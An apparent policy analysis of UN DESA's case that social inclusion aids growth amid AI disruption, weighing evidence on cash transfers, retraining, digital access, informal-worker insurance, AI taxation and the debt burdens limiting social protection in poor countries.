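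The extra money barely raised prices, which rose by 0.1 per cent on average and by less than 1 per cent even when payments peaked. The researchers suggest this was because many small businesses had time to spare. The average shop or workshop had 1.9 customers an hour, and a miller with nobody waiting can grind another sack of maize without hiring anyone or buying a machine.

When people spend money locally, those who receive it spend some of it locally again, as happens with miners' wages in a coal valley. Egger and colleagues estimate that people in the area spent about 76 cents of each extra dollar on local output, so one dollar leads to about $3.20 of further local spending. At 60 cents, the total would be only $1.50, so the result is very sensitive to how much people buy locally.

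For a more careful estimate, the researchers measured the rise in local output over 29 months, once by adding up spending and investment and once by adding up wages, profits and other income. The two results averaged about $2.50 of output for each dollar given. This estimate is very uncertain, with a standard error of 1.39, so the data are good evidence that local output rose but cannot rule out a rise of a dollar or less per dollar given.

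In 2026 the central estimate fell. Egger and colleagues had assumed that payments more than 2 kilometres away had no effect on a household. Park (2026), in *A Design-Based Approach to Testing and Inference in (Quasi-)Experiments with Spillovers*, used the experiment's lotteries to test that assumption. If it held, households with many paid villages 3 or 5 kilometres away should have fared the same as other households in similar circumstances. The test rejected the 2-kilometre limit and suggested that payments affected households 4 to 6 kilometres away.

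| | Original (2 km) | Park's re-analysis (4–6 km) |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in recipients' spending | $339 | $320 |
| Rise in non-recipients' spending | $335 | $225 |
| Rise in non-recipients' income | $225 | $81 |
| Output per dollar given | $2.52 | $1.60 |

Non-recipients' spending still clearly rose, but the rise in their income could now be due to chance. The standard error on the $1.60 is 1.10, so neither estimate is precise enough to rule out the other. Even the wider distances do not fully fit the data on spending and assets, perhaps because some effects reached everyone who used the same market. The lower figure is better to quote because it relies on a tested assumption and a separate model of the local economy gives a similar result, $1.54.

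Two trials in Rwanda found that cash helped recipients but did little for anyone else. *Cash versus Kind* (2021) compared ineligible families, who were too well off or too small to qualify for cash, in villages with and without transfers. Smaller transfers had no detectable effect on these families, while larger ones lowered their savings and raised vaccination rates, with no clear pattern. In *Using Household Grants to Benchmark the Cost Effectiveness* (2020), recipients were better off economically and psychologically after 14 months, but the trial found no economic spillovers. Neither trial was designed mainly to measure effects on neighbours, and both could have missed small ones. Kenya's results may depend on so much money going into one place at once.

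The Kenyan experiment shows that cash can raise demand for a couple of years where businesses have spare capacity, but it provides little evidence about growth over a decade. Firms sold more without investing much more, so there was little sign of a lasting rise in productivity. Most of the gains among non-recipients went to households too well off to qualify, and inequality in assets within villages rose slightly. The results also call for some caution because Paul Niehaus, one of the researchers, co-founded GiveDirectly and chaired its board, although the random assignment and Park's independent check reduce this concern.

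Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied a scheme closer to the social protection that governments run, a rural job guarantee in India. A reform, introduced in randomly chosen areas, made the scheme pay workers more reliably. Only 14 per cent of the rise in poor households' income came from the scheme. The rest came from other earnings, because workers who can count on the scheme can turn down farmers who offer too little. Park tested this study too, found that its assumptions about distance held up, and put the scheme's share of the rise at about 8 per cent. Higher wages are partly a transfer from employers, so the study is stronger evidence that poor workers gained than that the economy grew.

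### Taxes, benefits and the incentive to work

Donors from outside the area paid for the Kenyan transfers, but a government has to raise most of its money at home. Suppose it takes $1,000 in tax from an accountant in Nairobi, who would have spent $600 of it on Kenyan goods, and gives it to a family in Siaya that spends $760 of it on Kenyan goods. The first round of spending in the country rises by $160, compared with $760 when the money comes from abroad. A study of Siaya alone would include the family's extra spending but miss the drop in the accountant's.

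Taxes and benefits can also discourage work. If a mother earns an extra $100, pays $20 in tax and loses $60 in benefits because her income has gone up, she keeps only $20. The economist Arthur Okun compared redistribution to carrying water in a leaky bucket, since some of the money disappears on the way from rich to poor. If these losses are large, more social protection reduces output, the opposite of what UN DESA expects.

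Most evidence from poor countries suggests that cash payments do not discourage work. Abhijit Banerjee, Rema Hanna, Gabriel Kreindler and Benjamin Olken re-examined seven randomised trials of government cash programmes in six developing countries and found no consistent sign that people worked less. People who are short of food or tools may even work more once they can afford them. A recent trial in the United States found a clearer reduction in work. Low-income adults who received $1,000 a month for three years worked between one and two hours a week less than a comparison group that received $50 a month. That is a modest reduction for a large payment, but it would lower output if millions of people received the money.

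Santiago Levy, a former Mexican official, argued that the state rewards firms for staying informal if registered employees have to pay for health insurance through contributions while unregistered ones get it free. This objection matters more for countries with many informal workers. Studies of Mexico's free health insurance have mostly found small effects of this kind. A government can avoid the problem by giving everyone the same basic benefit and paying for it from general taxes, though higher taxes also have drawbacks.

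The best reply to the incentive argument is that insecurity also discourages productive choices. The ILO argues in its *World Social Protection Report 2024* (2024) that social protection encourages people to plan ahead and take productive risks. A farmer with no safety net may plant a hardy, low-value crop because her children would go hungry if a more valuable crop failed. In northern Ghana, Dean Karlan and colleagues gave randomly chosen farmers insurance against poor rains, and the insured farmers invested more and chose riskier crops. Pensions and child benefits probably affect such choices less than rainfall insurance does, because they are less closely tied to harvests.

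### Which way the cause runs

Rich countries can afford more social protection, so a link between protection and income doesn't show that protection made them rich. On average, social protection reaches only one person in four in low-income countries and less than half the population in lower-middle-income ones, according to the World Bank's *State of Social Protection Report 2025*. Comparing early and late investors could therefore easily become a comparison of rich countries such as Denmark with poor ones such as Chad. The same doubt applies to resilience. The United Nations reports that people in countries with strong social protection fared better in recent crises, but those countries also tend to have more hospitals and more jobs that people can do from home.

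UN DESA found that countries with similar incomes differ in inclusion, Annabaa reports. This only partly answers whether inclusion raises output, because it doesn't show whether the more inclusive countries grow faster. To find out, researchers would have to follow two countries with the same starting income for ten or twenty years. Even if the more inclusive one grew faster, inclusion might not be the cause, since competent officials might have produced both good pensions and good growth.

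Randomised trials avoid this problem because a lottery decides who gets the money, but no one can randomly assign national pension systems to countries. The next best evidence comes from reforms that reach some regions years before others for reasons unrelated to the regions' economic prospects. Knowing whether UN DESA drew on such reforms would help in assessing its 12 per cent estimate.

### Does inequality slow growth?

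Many economists have tried to answer the broader question by comparing countries' income inequality with their later growth. The best-known result in UN DESA's favour comes from a 2014 study by Jonathan Ostry, Andrew Berg and Charalambos Tsangarides at the International Monetary Fund, which had long worried about the cost of welfare states. They found that countries with less inequality after taxes and benefits grew faster and for longer, and that redistribution itself did no visible harm to growth except where it was very extensive.

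Other researchers have used similar data and reached different answers. Kristin Forbes found that when inequality rose within a country, faster growth tended to follow over the next few years. Robert Barro found that inequality went with slower growth in poor countries and faster growth in rich ones. To avoid reverse causation, many studies predict a country's inequality from its own past and use only the predicted part. Aart Kraay of the World Bank explained part of the disagreement by showing that these predictions are so weak that the data are consistent with inequality greatly harming growth, having no effect, or even helping it.

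UN DESA could fairly object that these studies measure the wrong thing, because overall inequality combines gaps that reward effort with gaps that reflect unequal opportunity. Higher pay for surgeons encourages people to complete twelve years of training, but a porter's daughter cannot respond to that incentive if her school has no science teacher. Gustavo Marrero and Juan Gabriel Rodríguez separated the two kinds of inequality for American states and found that inequality linked to people's backgrounds went with slower growth, while the remainder went with faster growth. Francisco Ferreira and colleagues could not confirm this across countries, where data on family background are much poorer.

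Evidence on specific barriers is therefore a better basis for UN DESA's case than these broad comparisons. The study of American doctors and lawyers tracks what happened as a particular barrier came down. A minister can't tell from a correlation between inequality and growth whether to spend more on science teachers, pensions or buses.

### If the growth never comes

The moral case for inclusion does not depend on any of these estimates. Article 22 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone, as a member of society, a right to social security, whether or not they will raise GDP. Disabled people would have the same claim to accessible polling stations even if UN DESA's estimate of 12 per cent turned out to be zero.

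The two arguments can lead to different priorities. Suppose a government has $1 million for training and can help either 1,000 unemployed graduates or 100 people with severe disabilities who need individual support at work. Helping the graduates would probably add more to output. A government that cared most about the people with the fewest alternatives might still choose to help the people with disabilities, and it could use a growth estimate only to work out how much output it was giving up.

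Growth is also a poor measure of whether a cash transfer achieves its purpose. Egger and colleagues count each dollar a household receives as a dollar gained, before any effect on its neighbours. If a taxpayer provided that dollar, the argument for the transfer is that a poor family needs it more than the taxpayer does. Even if the transfers had not raised output, a recipient family in Siaya would have received enough to cover nine months of its usual spending.

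## What governments are advised to do, and what has worked

UN DESA gives governments four priorities, which Xinhua lists as building people's capacity to adapt, connecting everyone to the new economy, making labour markets work for people, and promoting shared prosperity. The advice on connecting people is fairly specific about what to fund and where to start. On tax, the foreword calls for "equity-focused approaches" but leaves governments to decide the rates and who pays.

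Most of this is familiar UN advice. UN DESA's *World social situation 2025* (2025) had already called for fairer investment in people, decent work for all and progressive taxation. In February 2026, governments at the Commission for Social Development endorsed a draft resolution on coordinated, equitable and inclusive social policies, according to UN News' *UN social policy commission closes with calls to turn pledges into action* (2026). Few ministers would object to that, because it doesn't require them to choose between policies such as training schemes and pensions. Evaluations can help them choose, because some of these policies have worked far better than others.

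### Building people's capacity to adapt

According to Global Issues, UN DESA urges governments to invest in continuous training for workers whose jobs AI may replace or change, rather than focusing only on creating new jobs. The training is meant to move people from tasks that software now does cheaply to tasks that employers still pay for. A payroll clerk might learn to repair lifts, for example, but her income will rise only if the course teaches her the skill and a nearby employer trusts the certificate and has a vacancy.

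David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber (2018) combined more than 200 evaluations of job programmes from around the world. Training raised the share of participants in work by about 2 percentage points in the first year after the course, and by nearly 7 points in later years. Participants stop applying for jobs while they study, which helps explain the slow start. A minister who judges a training programme after six months may therefore close one that works.

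A review by Agarwal and Mani (2024) of randomised trials in developing countries found that training raised employment by about 4 percentage points, or about four extra people in work for every 100 trained, and earnings by about 8 per cent. For someone earning $150 a month, 8 per cent is $12, so a $500 course would take about three and a half years to pay for itself.

Training tied to particular employers can do much better. Year Up, an American charity, gives people aged 18 to 24 six months of classes in fields such as IT support, followed by a six-month internship. The companies that host the interns tell Year Up which skills they need and pay more than half of the cost. David Fein and colleagues followed 2,544 applicants, about two-thirds of whom were offered a place by lottery. Those offered a place earned less than the others during the training year. About eighteen months after the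 lottery, they were earning roughly $5,450 a quarter, 53 per cent more than the others' $3,560. Several years later, they still earned around a third more. The programme is expensive, at about $28,000 per participant, but the extra earnings more than covered the cost.

Lawrence Katz and colleagues (2022) studied why Year Up and similar American programmes succeed. Participants gained mainly because they got better-paid jobs, not because many more of them worked. The programmes taught skills that employers recognised and helped with problems such as transport. They also screened applicants for basic skills and motivation, so the results provide little evidence about people who would have failed the screening. Year Up would not have admitted a 52-year-old clerk with a mortgage, and she couldn't have lived on an intern's allowance.

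Laid-off workers of her age usually get something closer to the main American federal scheme, which paid for courses people chose themselves. In a randomised trial across 28 areas, access to this funding did not raise earnings over the next two and a half years. The comparison group could still get career advice, and many of its members found training elsewhere, so the trial was a better test of the funding than of the courses. Even so, the result suggests that governments should be wary of spending large sums on courses no employer has asked for.

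Training closely tied to one employer also has a drawback. In Uganda, Livia Alfonsi and colleagues (2020) compared six months of training inside a firm with six months at a vocational college. The firms' trainees gained sooner, but the college trainees eventually overtook them, partly because they had a certificate to show other employers. Being able to change employers matters if AI keeps changing which ones are hiring.

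*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025), by Benjamin Hyman and colleagues, provides the best evidence on AI specifically. It uses records of more than 1.6 million periods of training in American public programmes between 2012 and 2023, and compares trainees with similar people who received only help with their job search. Trainees from occupations exposed to AI gained from training, though about a quarter less than other trainees. Among these exposed workers, those who trained for occupations that use AI heavily gained 29 per cent less than those who chose more general courses. The trainees picked their own courses, and nearly all the records predate ChatGPT, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they give governments a reason to be careful about sending all displaced clerical workers on AI courses.

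How long a skill stays valuable can matter as much as how much it adds to pay. Suppose a year-long course costs $9,000, including lost wages, and raises pay by $3,000 a year. A short course costs $3,000 and raises pay by $1,500 a year:

| Years before AI makes the skill worthless | Net gain from the long course | Net gain from the short course |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −$3,000 | $0 |
| 4 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
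| 10 | $21,000 | $12,000 |

Nobody can say which row will apply to bookkeeping or web design. Gains from retraining faded even before generative AI. An earlier study by Hyman followed Americans who had lost jobs to foreign competition and qualified for retraining partly because they happened to get a lenient case officer. Over ten years they earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers whose applications had failed, but by the tenth year the two groups' annual earnings were the same. UN DESA is therefore right to ask for continuous training, but taking a course every few years means repeatedly giving up time and wages, and the lost wages are hardest to afford for the people who most need training.

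Wage insurance does not require guessing which skills will last. An American scheme covered workers aged 50 and over who had lost their jobs to trade. If they took a lower-paid job, it paid them half the difference, up to $10,000 over two years. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and just below the age limit. Those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years, and the researchers estimate that the scheme paid for itself through extra taxes and lower unemployment benefits. Congress let it lapse in 2022. The scheme would be a useful model for helping people displaced by AI, though it would help less where employers are not hiring.

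Hiring cuts in the United States have affected young people most. Wage insurance and retraining do not help graduates who never got a first job, because they have no previous wage to insure or occupation to leave. Paid internships like Year Up's suit them better because they provide the experience that employers no longer offer when software does the junior work. A government that chooses this policy also has to persuade companies to take interns.

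### Connecting everyone to the new economy

UN DESA wants governments to narrow the digital divide by expanding affordable internet access, digital infrastructure and technology training, especially in disadvantaged communities. The World Bank's *@ A Billion* (2026) similarly stresses affordable devices, data and skills, and sets a target of 600 million people using broadband by 2030. Even if all 600 million are offline now, they make up just over a quarter of the 2.2 billion people without internet access.

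Global Issues reports that at the launch, Rashmi Banga cited India and China for bringing AI into the school curriculum, and France for making access to digital infrastructure a legal right. The three examples differ more than this list suggests, and none has yet been shown to reduce exclusion.

India's Central Board of Secondary Education, a national board with about 30,000 schools, has offered AI as an optional subject since 2019. About 790,000 pupils took it in Classes 9 and 10 in the 2024–25 school year, but only about 50,000 did in the last two years of school. Together, these pupils were about one in 300 of the country's nearly 250 million. In October 2025, the education ministry announced that lessons in AI and computational thinking would start in Class 3, when children are about eight, from the 2026–27 school year.

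Many Indian schools will struggle to teach this well. More than a third had no internet connection in 2024–25, according to the government's school census. The 2024 Annual Status of Education Report, a large household survey, found that fewer than half of rural Class 5 children could read a Class 2 text. Teachers can introduce some of the ideas without a computer, for instance by having children sort cards by a rule. But a child who can't read a chatbot's answers will get little use from it, so for many pupils, reading lessons are the more urgent preparation for AI.

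China's education ministry wants nearly all primary and secondary schools to teach AI by 2030. Schools in Beijing have had to teach it for at least eight hours a year since September 2025, either as a separate course or within subjects such as science. That is less than an hour a month, which is enough time to explain that chatbots can be wrong but too little to train programmers. National guidelines issued in 2025 also bar primary pupils from using open-ended AI text and image generators on their own. China's plan is more realistic than India's because nearly all Chinese schools are already online, but rural schools will find it harder to recruit teachers who know the subject.

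Most pupils in these lessons won't look for work for years, so the closest evidence comes from studies of older technology in schools. Jing Liu, Cameron Conrad and David Blazar found that taking a computer science course at high school in the US state of Maryland made pupils more likely to get a degree in the subject and raised their early earnings. Those pupils started work when employers were competing for junior programmers, which they do much less now. Julián Cristia and colleagues found no improvement in maths or reading from a programme that gave laptops to primary schools in rural Peru. Teachers there got little help in using the laptops for lessons.

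The World Bank advises developing countries to make sure their national systems can work with several AI platforms and providers. An education ministry that designs its whole course around one company's chatbot may find it hard to refuse the price the company asks when the contract comes up for renewal.

France's legal right to internet access consists of several rules, most of which protect people who already have a connection. In 2009 the Constitutional Council reviewed a law against online piracy and held that freedom of expression includes freedom to use the internet, so an administrative agency could not cut people off without a judge. Under the 2016 Digital Republic Act, if a household can't pay its internet bill and asks a local solidarity fund for help, the provider has to keep the connection running until the fund decides. The provider may slow it down, as long as email and websites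 still work.

Since 2021, French law has also treated adequate, affordable broadband as part of universal service, the basic telephone and internet services that should be available to everyone. The government can require a company to provide it where the market does not. This helps people in remote areas, but it does not provide free connections, laptops or lessons. In 2021, around 15 per cent of people in France aged 15 and over had not used the internet recently or lacked basic digital skills, according to the national statistics office.

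For these people, the right to deal with the state offline may matter more than the right to an internet connection. In 2022 France's highest administrative court ruled that if the government required foreigners to apply for residence permits online, it also had to offer another way for those who could not use the website even with help. Keeping a counter open costs little compared with a national broadband network, and it helps from the first day. UN DESA's advice, as reported at the launch, does not mention keeping an offline option.

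*The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa* (2019), by Jonas Hjort and Jonas Poulsen, is the best-known study of how internet access affects employment. When undersea cables reached African coasts around 2010, places close to the land cables that carried the traffic inland got much faster internet, while nearby places further from those cables did not. Hjort and Poulsen compared how employment changed in the two groups, using data from 12 countries. They found that fast internet raised the chance that a person had a job by between 3 and 13 per cent, depending on the survey. People with only primary education also gained. Data on firms suggested that more companies opened and that existing ones exported more.

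David Roodman (2024) rechecked the study and found that most of its results do not hold up when he maps respondents differently or changes the definition of a connected place. Hjort and Poulsen had counted people within 500 metres of a cable as connected. Some of the surveys deliberately shift recorded locations by up to several kilometres to protect privacy, so many respondents may have been put in the wrong group. The study is still some evidence that faster internet can create jobs, but its results depend too much on these choices to be used to forecast how many jobs a new cable will bring.

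Kalvin Bahia and colleagues used survey data to study Nigerian households as mobile broadband spread between 2010 and 2016. Spending rose and poverty fell in places that got coverage, mainly because more people worked, especially women. Phone companies may choose to build in areas that are about to prosper, so this evidence is also open to doubt. But it follows the same households over time and does not depend on a 500-metre line.

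Most people who are offline already have coverage, so studies of price are more useful for getting them online than studies of cables. Since 2011, the American cable company Comcast has offered poor families internet access for about $10 a month. George Zuo compared eligible and ineligible families in areas with more and less Comcast coverage and found that employment rose among the eligible families, partly because more of them looked for work. Americans apply for most jobs online, which a discount makes easier. A labourer in rural Bihar usually hears about work from a neighbour, so the same discount would probably help him less in finding a job.

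### Making labour markets work for people

Besides support for coal regions, UN DESA asks for job creation and fairness in labour policy. But for most workers in poor countries, the most important question is how to get insurance without an employer who pays into it. The ILO estimates that 52.4 per cent of the world's people had at least one form of social protection in 2023, up from 42.8 per cent in 2015. That figure includes people who are protected against only some risks, such as a mother who gets a small child benefit but would have nothing to live on if she were injured. Only about one in six unemployed people receives unemployment benefits.

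In a report described by Disability Insider (2026), the ILO argues that social protection should continue as people move between jobs, industries and forms of employment. It recommends paying for this through social security contributions and progressive taxes, with subsidies for workers who can contribute only a little. The insurance has to belong to the worker rather than the job, so that a woman who works in a factory for six years, sells food for ten and cleans offices for five doesn't lose what she has paid in.

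Brazil has tried this since 2009, when it began letting self-employed people such as hairdressers, street vendors and house painters register online as individual microentrepreneurs. Since 2011 their social security contribution has been only 5 per cent of the minimum wage, about 81 reais (roughly $15) a month in 2026, plus a few reais in other taxes. In return they get sickness and maternity pay and, after enough years, a pension equal to the minimum wage. Registered workers can also issue invoices, so a painter can work for a company that refuses to pay cash. More than 15 million people have registered.

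The subsidy is very generous. A woman who contributes 5 per cent of the minimum wage for fifteen years (180 months) pays in the equivalent of nine monthly minimum wages. Her pension pays one minimum wage a month, so she recovers her contributions in nine months, ignoring interest, and may draw the pension for twenty years. Other taxpayers and contributors cover the rest. This is a reasonable way to keep people out of poverty in old age, but it is closer to a tax-funded pension with a small required contribution than to insurance.

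Rudi Rocha, Gabriel Ulyssea and Laísa Rachter found that in the scheme's early years, making registration simpler and free had little effect on its own. When the government also cut the contribution, more businesses registered, but these were mostly existing informal businesses. Many people who register fall behind on their payments, and those who stop for long enough lose their sickness cover. The low contribution also gives employers a reason to replace employees with contractors. Employer and worker together normally pay 27.5 per cent of the minimum wage in social security for an employee on that wage, so a salon saves a good deal if its hairdressers register as independent businesses and keep working the same hours, but the hairdressers lose paid holidays and severance pay.

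A government that wants to copy Brazil therefore has to decide how large a subsidy it can afford and how to stop employers from abusing the scheme. It could instead give everyone a basic benefit funded by taxes, so that nobody loses coverage by missing a payment. Thailand did this with health care in 2001, when it brought nearly everyone without other insurance into a public scheme that charged 30 baht (less than a dollar) per visit. Jonathan Gruber, Nathaniel Hendren and Robert Townsend found that poor people used hospitals more afterwards and that infant mortality fell in poorer provinces. The scheme suits street vendors because they don't have to prove what they earn or who employs them.

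Governments also need a way to find informal workers quickly when a crisis hits. During the pandemic, Togo paid cash by mobile phone to people who had listed an informal job on the voter register. For a later round in rural areas, researchers used machine learning to estimate from phone records who was poor. Emily Aiken and colleagues (2022) found that this method missed fewer of the poorest people than paying everyone in the poorest districts. It could not find people without phones, and it was less accurate than a detailed household survey would have been, but Togo had no such survey. The method is most useful in an emergency, when there is no time to make a more accurate list.

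### Promoting shared prosperity

A tax is progressive if people with higher incomes pay a larger share of their income. Suppose a country charges nothing on the first $10,000 of income, 20 per cent on the next $40,000, and 40 per cent on anything above that:

| Income | Tax | Share of income |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $0 | 0% |
| $20,000 | $2,000 | 10% |
| $50,000 | $8,000 | 16% |
| $200,000 | $68,000 | 34% |

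A raise from $50,000 to $51,000 adds $400 to the earner's tax, because the 40 per cent rate applies only to the last $1,000. Many people wrongly believe that moving into a higher band reduces their take-home pay.

Taxes on wages may miss much of what AI adds to incomes, because the owners of successful companies gain mostly from the rising value of their shares. Many countries tax such gains at a lower rate than wages, and only when the owner sells. If the person with $200,000 in the table made all of it as gains from selling shares, and the country taxed such gains at 20 per cent, they would owe $40,000 instead of $68,000. If they kept the shares, they would owe nothing. "Equity-focused" taxation could mean closing this gap between the taxes on wages and on share gains.

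A tax system can also look progressive and still hurt the poor. In low-income countries few people pay income tax, so governments rely heavily on taxes on goods. Nora Lustig and colleagues added up the taxes households pay and the cash benefits and subsidies they receive in several dozen countries. In a few of them, including Ethiopia, Ghana and Tanzania, more people were extremely poor after taxes and cash benefits than before. The calculation excludes schools and clinics, which many of those families value but can't use to buy food. In such countries, exempting basic foods from tax or raising cash benefits would help the poor more in the short run than raising the top rate of income tax.

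In 2026, people also debated ways of sharing AI's gains directly. In April, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every American a stake in growth from AI. It also proposed making the tax system rely more on capital and less on wages. Anthropic had published a list of options in October 2025, without endorsing them all. They included a tax on the units of text that AI models produce and a national fund that would own shares in AI. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a tax on companies that replace workers with machines.

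| Proposal | Who would pay at first | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on the text AI models produce | AI companies and their customers | It makes useful tools dearer, and the models can run abroad |
| Tax on automation | Employers that replace staff | Nobody can say exactly what counts as automation |
| Higher taxes on profits and capital gains | Shareholders | Companies can move profits abroad or invest less |
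| Public wealth fund | Taxpayers, or companies that hand over shares | The money takes years to build up and depends on share prices |

A tax on automation is hard to design because automation is hard to define. An invoice system that lets a firm manage without two clerks is the same kind of product as the spreadsheet that let an earlier firm manage without ten. Taxing all such tools would discourage firms from becoming more productive, and higher productivity makes better wages possible. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning (2023) calculated that a government weighing lower inequality against lost output should tax industrial robots at between 1 and 3.7 per cent. That would slow the replacement of workers slightly and raise little money. AI may affect wages more than industrial robots did, which would justify a higher rate, but the calculation still suggests that the tax can only be a small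 part of the solution.

Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood argue in *Public Finance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that if AI replaces a lot of labour, governments could rely more on taxing what people buy. These taxes are hard to avoid because they apply where the customer lives, not where the company puts its servers. But on their own, they take a larger share of income from the poor. If a poor family spends all of its $10,000 income and a rich one spends half of its $200,000, a 15 per cent tax on spending takes 15 per cent of the poor family's income and 7.5 per cent of the rich one's. A government would need to return some of the money as benefits to offset this. A payment of $1,500 to each family would cancel the poor family's tax and reduce the rich family's net tax from $15,000 to $13,500.

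One advantage of a wealth fund is that its payments don't depend on anyone having a job. Alaska has invested part of its oil revenue in such a fund since the 1970s and pays each resident a yearly dividend, often between $1,000 and $2,000. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the payments did not reduce employment overall, though more people worked part-time. Alaska's oil belongs to the state, but a government that wanted a stake in AI companies would have to buy it, tax the companies for it or persuade them to give it away. AI companies may like the idea partly because a fund that held their shares would give voters a financial reason to oppose rules that lower the companies' profits.

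The payments could be small for a long time. Suppose AI companies are worth a total of $10 trillion and the United States acquires a tenth of them. If the fund pays out 4 per cent of its value a year, it would distribute $40 billion, or about $118 for each of 340 million Americans. For a family of four, that might cover a month's groceries at most. If AI made the companies ten times as valuable, each person would receive nearly $1,200 a year. The fund is therefore best seen as insurance against a future in which owners receive most of the income.

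These schemes would also exclude people in other countries. If the same $40 billion were shared among everyone in the world, each person would get about $5 a year. An American fund would pay nothing to a call-centre worker in Manila who lost her job to American software, while the shareholders who gained from that software would also receive the fund's dividend. The Philippines could tax some of the software's sales there, but not the profits made by replacing Filipino workers who served customers in Ohio.

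## Who can pay for it

Inclusion costs the most, relative to income, in the countries with the least to spend. High-income countries spend an average of 16.2 per cent of GDP on social protection other than health care, while low-income countries spend 0.8 per cent, according to Global Issues' *Half the world lacks social protection amid climate crisis, ILO warns* (2024). In a country with a GDP of $900 per person, 0.8 per cent is about $7 per person a year. Many low-income countries' governments are also heavily in debt.

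### How many poor countries are in trouble

A government is in debt distress when it is unable, or nearly unable, to meet its debt payments. At the launch of UN DESA's report, Guterres said that nearly half of the world's poorest countries were in debt distress or at high risk of it, according to Global Issues. The IMF's latest list, dated 31 March 2026, has 9 countries in debt distress, 23 at high risk, 27 at moderate risk and 8 at low risk. The first two groups make up 32 of the 67 rated countries, or 48 per cent.

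To rate a country, IMF and World Bank staff forecast its debt and debt payments over ten years and compare them with limits that have signalled trouble in the past. The limits are lower for countries with weaker institutions and smaller reserves. Payments on foreign debt should not exceed 14, 18 or 23 per cent of government revenue for countries with weak, medium or strong capacity to carry debt. If the limit is 18 per cent, a country is at moderate risk when its forecast peaks at 16 per cent but a simulated drought or fall in exports would push payments to 20 per cent. It is at high risk when the forecast itself peaks at 19 per cent. Staff can then adjust the rating. Countries that have stopped paying some lenders or are renegotiating their debts usually count as being in distress.

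Only about 5 per cent of high-risk ratings have been followed by debt distress within two years, according to the IMF and World Bank's *Review of the Bank-Fund Debt Sustainability Framework for Low Income Countries* (2026). This may be partly because the ratings prompt governments to change their policies, and because the World Bank gives the poorest high-risk countries grants instead of loans. IMF staff judge debt to be unsustainable in only seven of the 32 countries in the two worst groups, including Ethiopia, Laos and Mozambique.

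The list may be too optimistic in other ways. Yemen's "moderate" rating dates from September 2014, before the worst of its civil war. Senegal's dates from 2023, a year before a new government announced that its predecessor had hidden much of its borrowing. The ratings also give too little weight to debts owed to local banks, and these debts have grown. The IMF and World Bank plan to correct this, partly by looking at interest as a share of revenue.

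### What interest crowds out

Suppose a government raises 15 per cent of GDP in revenue and spends a fifth of it on interest. Lenders receive 3 per cent of GDP, which leaves 12 per cent for teachers, nurses, roads, police and everything else. Some of the interest may be worth paying, if the loan built a power station that now brings in taxes. But the government has to pay it before deciding what else to fund, and a minister who needs to save money can postpone a child benefit more easily than a bond payment.

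New loans are making this worse. Governments eligible to borrow from the International Development Association (IDA), the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries, paid an average of 8.2 per cent on new loans from private lenders in 2025, the highest rate since 1989, according to the World Bank's *Developing Countries’ External Debt Surges to Record $9.4 Trillion* (2026). That was 5.5 percentage points more than they paid to governments and international lenders. At those rates, the first year's interest on a $100 million loan is $8.2 million from a private lender and $2.7 million from a public one.

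Guterres also said interest payments were the highest in a generation relative to revenue. The World Bank's figures measure the price of new loans, so they support this only indirectly. UN Trade and Development counted a record 61 developing countries that spent at least a tenth of their revenue on interest in 2024.

Low- and middle-income countries paid $1.4 trillion on their debts in 2025. Much of this was repayment of principal, which governments often cover with new loans, and larger middle-income economies owed most of it. The total happens to match the ILO's estimate of what basic social protection would cost these countries each year, but comparing debt payments with social spending, as campaigners sometimes do, is misleading for these reasons.

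### What basic protection would cost

The ILO's most recent full estimate is by Cattaneo, Schwarzer and colleagues (2024), in *Financing gap for universal social protection*. It covers health care and five cash benefits, for children, mothers of newborns, unemployed people, older people and people with severe disabilities. The extra 3.3 per cent of GDP that low- and middle-income countries would need on average hides an enormous difference:

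| Extra cost per year, as a share of GDP | Low-income countries | Lower-middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Five cash benefits | 19.8% | 2.3% |
| Essential health care | 32.5% | 4.6% |
| Total | 52.3% | 6.9% |
| Part of the total that 3% of GDP would pay for | 6% | 43% |

In a typical lower-middle-income country, a government that pays 3 per cent of GDP in interest could fund all five cash benefits with that money. In a typical low-income country, the same share of GDP would cover less than a sixth of their cost.

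To estimate the cost of each cash benefit, the researchers multiply the number of people who should get it but don't by the size of the payment, which they tie to the national poverty line. A child gets a quarter of the poverty line. Suppose a country produces $600 per person a year, its poverty line is $500 a year, and 40 per cent of its people are children, none of whom gets a benefit. Paying each child $125 would cost $50 per inhabitant, or 8.3 per cent of GDP. In a country that produces $3,000 per person, has a poverty line of $900, and needs to reach children who make up only 15 per cent of its people, the cost would be 1.1 per cent of GDP. The cost is so high in the poorest countries mainly because their poverty lines are large relative to what they produce per person.

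The 52.3 per cent average is still shaky because it depends heavily on Sudan, whose gap is 380 per cent of its GDP. Sudan's figure reflects war and a collapsing currency more than the cost of pensions. If Sudan's economy was worth about $26 billion, as IMF figures from that time suggest, its gap makes up almost a third of the total for low-income countries. Without Sudan, the average would be about 37 per cent of GDP.

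Kidd, Athias and Claxton (2025), of the consultancy Development Pathways, argue in *Universal Social Security Is Feasible in Low-Income Countries* that even the 19.8 per cent for cash benefits is far too high and has led many people to believe that poor countries cannot afford social security without aid. The ILO has published a reply. A later paper from the same consultancy, *Beyond unaffordability* (2025), puts the average for low- and middle-income countries at 2.65 per cent of GDP and finds that its estimates differ from the ILO's mainly in the poorest countries. The two averages are not really comparable, because the ILO's 3.3 per cent includes 2 percentage points for health care, while the 2.65 per cent covers only tax-financed social security benefits.

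The dispute matters less if governments expand coverage gradually. Reaching another 2 per cent of the population each year would cost low-income countries an extra 0.4 per cent of GDP, according to the ILO's *Closing the financing gap for universal social protection*. The cost accumulates because people who joined in earlier years still need their benefits. If each step cost the same share of GDP, the extra cost would reach 4 per cent of GDP after ten years. At this pace, a country that now covers a quarter of its people would need almost four decades to reach everyone.

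### Taxes at home

Taxes are the most dependable source of money for pensions and benefits, which have to be paid for decades. IMF economists estimated in 2023 that low-income countries could increase tax revenue by up to 9 per cent of GDP if they improved both their tax rules and the institutions that enforce them. That would be a large increase, but it would take many years and still cover less than half of the ILO's figure for cash benefits.

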